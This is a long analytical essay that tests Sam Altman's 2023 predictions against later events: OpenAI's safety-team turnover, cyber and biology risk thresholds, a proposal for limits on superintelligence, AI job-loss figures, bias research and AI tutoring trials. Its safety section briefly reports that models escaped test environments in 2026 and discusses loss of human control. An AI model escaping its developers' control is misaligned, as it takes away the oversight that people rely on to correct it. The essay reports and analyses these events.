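OpenAI's safety teams have been less stable than its rules. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, when both men left. Fortune reported that the team never got the promised computing power. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had also left, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized".

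In February 2026 OpenAI again disbanded a safety team, this time mission alignment, and moved its members elsewhere in the company, according to *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had once led mission alignment, left during the summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the Preparedness team too, but OpenAI denies this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The Associated Press reported that in October the company fired three safety researchers, who dispute its reasons.

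A team's work can continue after the team is closed. OpenAI said in August that it was adding monitoring throughout development and giving more computing power to studying how its models reason. But researchers scattered among product groups have no leader whose main job is to object, and after so many changes it is hard for outsiders to know who would object.

### The dangers he named, three years later

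Hacking is the danger that has advanced fastest. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach that level. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

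That is close to what Altman described to Noah. Skilled people can also find such flaws, so the threshold depends more on independence and breadth than on any single feat. But no human team can work through many hardened systems as fast as a machine can.

The attacks of autumn 2026 were less exotic. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The agency found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but did not think they were new in kind. It believed that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Many of the attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones.

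This is only partly reassuring, because it describes attackers who mostly lacked the best tools. OpenAI expects models made around the world, including open ones, to approach the level of today's best. Brockman has described a "defenders window", a limited time in which the owners of computer systems can use frontier AI to find and fix flaws in those systems before attackers do. If he is right, the outcome depends on how many owners do this in time.

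The evidence on engineered pathogens is thinner, and much of it comes from the companies. In June 2025 OpenAI said its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. The *Frontier Governance Framework* places a model in the middle of three tiers if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the top tier if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without people.

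These tiers measure how much help a model could give, not how many people would try to cause a pandemic or how often they would fail. OpenAI also treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out, so a high rating may reflect caution more than proof. According to a summary by Longport, Altman has called biology the greatest AI safety problem of 2026 and wants society to become more resilient, because he doubts that anyone can block every misuse. This is very different from telling Noah that such things must be prevented, though it may be more realistic.

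OpenAI's 2025 framework treats the danger of a model escaping its developer for good only as a subject for research. Models escaped from test environments in 2026, which made the danger easier to take seriously, though none of those escapes was a permanent escape from a developer.

### From Davos to a proposal for limits

At Davos in January 2024, Altman also said that AGI would come in the "reasonably close-ish future" and would change the world "much less than we all think". Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says Human-Tier AI Is Coming Soon*, thought this was an easy thing for a rich man to say. The Davos remark doesn't strictly contradict what Altman told Noah, since one can think that AGI will probably change little but has a small chance of killing a great many people. But an audience that heard only the Davos remark would have formed a very different idea of his views.

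The conversation with Theo Von in July 2025 is the clearest example of this. Von was friendly and curious, like Noah, and asked Altman what he feared about AI. Altman mentioned his unease when a new model answered a question he could not, then the effect of heavy use on people's mental health. Mowshowitz complained that Altman left out loss of control and human extinction, and argued that ignoring the largest risks was central to how Altman gave interviews. Lichtenberg, who had no such complaint about Altman, also noticed that neither Altman nor Von had addressed warnings that AI could endanger human life.

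Altman did tell Von that there were real risks and that an honest person should feel both excited and scared, and Von didn't press him. But when Noah asked much the same question nineteen months earlier, Altman talked about pathogens, hacking and runaway models. His fears may have changed in the meantime, or he may have preferred not to discuss them publicly that year. Either way, Von's listeners learned less about the dangers than Noah's did, even though OpenAI was by then testing for them.

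By November 2026 he was talking about control again. He told The New York Times that people might hand control to AI by accident or by design, and that doing it deliberately was a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He said he and Brockman agreed on that but differed over how great the risks were and what to do about them.

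On 30 November the two men published a joint proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

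The dangers Altman listed for Noah all involve a model doing something plainly harmful. He and Brockman now also worry about a model that behaves well. They argue that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This argument also counts against simply trusting iterative deployment, since users can't report faults in something they can't understand.

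Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had already argued in May 2023 that the public should set the limits and goals of such systems democratically, as The Decoder reported at the time. In 2026 OpenAI added a suggested measure, perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A score of ten means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it had to pick from ten equally likely ones.

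It is an odd measure of the dangers Altman has named. Two models might predict text equally well while one, after further training, is far better at breaking into computers. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a similar complaint on 4 December, adding that labs could easily game the score.

The larger gaps are practical. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that refused. They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. "If only there was someone who could do something about it," wrote Landymore, who found this comical coming from the head of one of the largest AI companies.

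That is a little unfair, because OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", and a company that stops alone gives its rivals time. But laboratories can act before they have an agreement. On the day of the proposal, Anthropic's Amodei announced two short but specific delays. His company would put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

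## What did they say about jobs and inequality, and what has happened since?

Noah left his main point about jobs until the end. He reminded Altman of his CEO of the Year title and the power he would have over the future. Then he asked Altman to remember how it felt to be fired, because his technology was "gonna put many people in a similar position". Mollman reported that Noah also said he could see humanity in Altman and hoped Altman would think about this constantly.

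Noah made the forecast, and Altman did not dispute it. He answered by quoting a note he had written to himself early that Saturday, so by his account he had made the connection himself before the directors called. The note, as he quoted it, is about how to treat people who lose their jobs and blame him. It does not settle whether he could do anything to save those jobs.

### Being fired and being replaced

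Like people who lose their jobs to software, Altman had his future decided by others without being heard, and he was shocked and angry. His case was worse in one respect, because the board had publicly questioned his honesty, which doesn't happen to a clerk replaced by a chatbot.

But the firing did not reduce demand for Altman's skills, as Microsoft's offer showed. He was already rich, and he was back at OpenAI in less than a fortnight. When a company lays off a customer service agent because software is cheaper, other employers may be buying the same software. Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) that Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, found displaced workers were taking about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over fared worst.

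Many of the people AI affects may never be fired. A graduate who sends out a hundred applications and hears nothing has no specific event to look back on and can't tell whether AI is to blame. Altman's experience of being fired is a poor guide to that kind of loss, but Noah was asking for sympathy and didn't claim that the two situations were equal.

### From "full stop" to "delighted to be wrong"

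Altman had talked about job losses for years. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Would Like the Record to Show* quotes him as saying in 2015, "My job is to help people destroy jobs", and in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop". In October 2023 he told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that people would have to "do something about this transition". Little about employment had changed by the following January, yet he said at Davos that AGI would "change jobs much less than we all think", as Tangermann reported.

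In 2025 he usually combined the warning with reassurance. In January he said on a podcast that the whole economy would eventually transform, but that "we always find new jobs" (Fortune, 2025). *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that he told Theo Von in July that the transition would be deeply unsettling for people who lost their livelihoods. By August, it reports, he was saying that "some classes of jobs will totally go away", but that if he were graduating at that time, he would feel like the luckiest kid in history. In December he told the television host Jimmy Fallon that jobs might change over "pretty fast" but that he had "no doubt" people would find new ones.

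Altman came closest to a retraction in May 2026, when he spoke by video to a bank's conference in Sydney. He said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". He no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), though he added that the risk was still real. He explained that he had let an AI answer his messages but had gone back to writing some replies himself, because people care about dealing with people. This is weak evidence, because someone writing to the head of OpenAI wants to reach him in particular, whereas a customer chasing a refund may be happy with a machine.

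Gizmodo pointed out that this change in Altman's view came as OpenAI was preparing to go public. The timing is convenient, but he had been just as reassuring at Davos more than two years earlier.

In October, Altman told students at Stanford's business school that AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, though more slowly than many expect. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026) also quotes him complaining that MBA students always want to do "the thing that was cool five years ago". He advised them to start companies during this period of upheaval. *Sam Altman Says Gen Z Are Lame for Not Worshipping AI* (Landymore, 2026) presented this as an attack on young jobseekers in general. That stretches a remark about MBA students, but advice to start a company is of limited use to someone who needs a salary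 next month.

These statements can be reconciled, because AI could destroy many jobs while people find others. Most of them are hard to test, since "we always find new jobs" has no deadline, and "wide swaths" and "pretty fast" have no numbers. In the strangest forecast, which also has the clearest date, Altman said in 2025 that a graduate of 2035 could very well be leaving on a spaceship to explore the solar system in a well-paid new job, according to Fore (2025), in *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*. His expectation about entry-level work was definite enough to test, and he has admitted that it was wrong.

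### What the employment figures show

The most quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. It counts announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026 and 142,393 in the year to that point, or 21 per cent of all announced cuts, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The total blamed on AI since 2023 was 214,218. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) covers 148 million American jobs, and this year's AI cuts equal about one in a thousand of them.

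That count relies on the reasons companies give for job cuts. Blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming weak sales, and Altman himself warned in early 2026 that companies would use AI as an excuse, according to Gizmodo. Some announced cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. But the count leaves out employers who keep quiet about AI or simply stop hiring. The November figure was more than 16 times October's, a jump too large to reflect the actual spread of AI through the economy.

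Blumenfeld reports in *Challenger Report* (2026) that announced job cuts of all kinds fell by 41 per cent from the year before. But more than half of that fall came from a steep drop in government cuts, which had been very high in 2025. Technology companies announced 16 per cent more cuts than a year earlier.

Goldman has a similar estimate of 208,000 layoffs tied to AI since May 2023. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares that figure with 319,000 construction jobs building data centres. The comparison is useful for judging total national employment, but few laid-off graphic designers can move straight into construction.

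The evidence on young workers is more worrying. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tracked millions of workers using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, even after adjusting for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. According to Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab put the shortfall for that age group at about 19 per cent.

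Payroll records show who has a job, so they don't depend on employers' excuses. But they can't fully separate the effects of AI from those of other changes that hit the same occupations, such as higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found almost no effect in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 per cent. Both studies may be right, because a small average effect can hide a large effect on beginners, and the effects may differ between Denmark and America.

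The American unemployment rate was 4.1 per cent in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), so Altman was right that no apocalypse had come. He also sounded relieved about entry-level jobs, which was less justified because the signs of damage are clearest there. The Stanford figures don't strictly refute him, since he never said how many losses he had expected.

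Adoption figures suggest it is still early. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data in Lichtenberg's article of December 2026, though the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 per cent use it daily. Neither survey measures job losses, and a firm may count as an adopter whether it has automated a department or has one person drafting emails with a chatbot.

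Goldman thinks most job losses from AI are still to come. Its economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns, and the bank estimates that AI could displace one worker in eleven, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If Briggs is right, job figures from a growing economy will understate the eventual losses, and the next recession will be a much better test of what Altman said in Sydney.

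### "Far less racist, far less sexist"

Altman also told Noah that AI would help combat injustice. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said that AI systems would not have "the same deep flaws that all humans do", and that developers would be able to make them "far less racist, far less sexist, far less biased". But a month earlier, he had appeared in San Francisco with Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI. Both warned of the technology's risks, according to The Stanford Daily's *OpenAI CEO, Algorithmic Justice League founder call for responsible and equitable AI* (2023).

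His claim is about what developers can achieve, so one biased model doesn't refute it, but researchers can test how close developers have come. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked them to judge the writers. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 69 per cent of the African American English speakers and 62 per cent of the others. Training with human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable but had not removed this prejudice.

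Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models which job applicants to interview, changing only the details that signalled race and sex. Telling the models to be fair worked in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent in favour of Black and female applicants. The researchers then found the directions in the models' internal calculations that tracked race and sex and neutralised them, which reduced the gaps to below 2.5 per cent.

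That supports the word "made" in Altman's claim, because nobody can edit a hiring manager this way, but it gives less support to "far less". For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to big companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The two experiments measure different things, but the gap among human employers is no larger than some of the gaps that remained in the corrected models. One model may also screen applicants for thousands of employers, so anyone it treats unfairly could meet the same prejudice at all of them.

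### Who benefits from a cheap tutor?

Altman's forecast that AI would be "a force for economic justice" is a hope, since he gave no measure of justice and no date. He usually argues that AI makes expertise cheap, so people who can't afford a tutor or easily see a doctor gain most. He told Jimmy Fallon that AI was an "equalizing force", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman tells Jimmy Fallon that AI is the 'equalizing force'*. In another interview, he hoped AI would reduce income inequality but thought society might have to reconsider its social contract, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)*.

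He has a good case on access. About one in six of the world's internet users use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *The participation economy*. That doesn't show whether they are better off. Schools have begun to produce evidence on this, but three randomized trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 reached different results.

In Sierra Leone, teachers led eight weeks of lessons with Google's Gemini tutor. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a year of typical progress there and enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, reported this in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied Khan Academy's online lessons in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The lessons produced small gains, which were similar with or without an AI tutor. Pupils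 seldom used the tutor. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

The trials differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, and test scores and course grades measure different things. Supervision plausibly matters. Teachers in Sierra Leone decided when and how pupils used the tutor, while pupils in Tennessee could ignore it. University students may have let it do work they needed to do themselves.

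The Sierra Leone result is encouraging for Altman because it comes from one of the world's poorest countries. But the stronger pupils gained most, so a tutor like that could narrow the gap between Sierra Leone and richer countries while widening the gap between pupils in the same class.

There is less evidence about medicine. One project that OpenAI chose to fund in 2026 will test an AI system for organising patients' records in Brazil's public hospitals, using only synthetic or anonymised data. The system may help eventually, but the test won't show whether poor patients get better care.

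### What OpenAI has done for displaced workers

OpenAI has spent money on the problem, mostly on training and research. In *Expanding economic opportunity with AI* (2025), it promised to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. It also announced a platform to match those workers with employers, which Fortune (2025) described as help with a disruption that ChatGPT had partly caused. The training may get some people hired, though it also teaches them to use the kind of product OpenAI sells.

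The largest pledge came in May 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation committed an initial $250 million to measuring AI's economic effects, supporting workers and testing ways to share the gains. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, which sets out the pledge, Siddarth and Zaremba mention public wealth funds and insurance against lost wages, and admit that the evidence for traditional retraining is mixed. The sum is small beside the foundation's wealth, at about a tenth of 1 per cent of its stake in the company, which would have been worth roughly $220 billion at that month's valuation. However, the foundation can't easily spend shares in a private company, and it calls the money a first instalment.

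In August OpenAI gave a total of $1 million, plus credits for using its models, to 14 independent projects, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, will use its share to design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes. That would suit the worker in Noah's comparison. But the projects run for six months and report in 2027, and a government would then have to adopt the idea.

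Altman had also helped fund a trial of direct payments that began well before the interview. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports that 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. Such payments might help displaced workers, but the trial did not select people who had lost jobs to AI.

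Gizmodo dismissed the foundation's pledge as an attempt to repair OpenAI's reputation, since the company will keep selling its technology to employers who want to replace people. OpenAI could reply that it can't pay for a national safety net, and that governments need tested ideas before they build one. But Noah had asked Altman to keep displaced workers in mind while creating the technology, and these programmes don't change OpenAI's decisions about what to build and sell.
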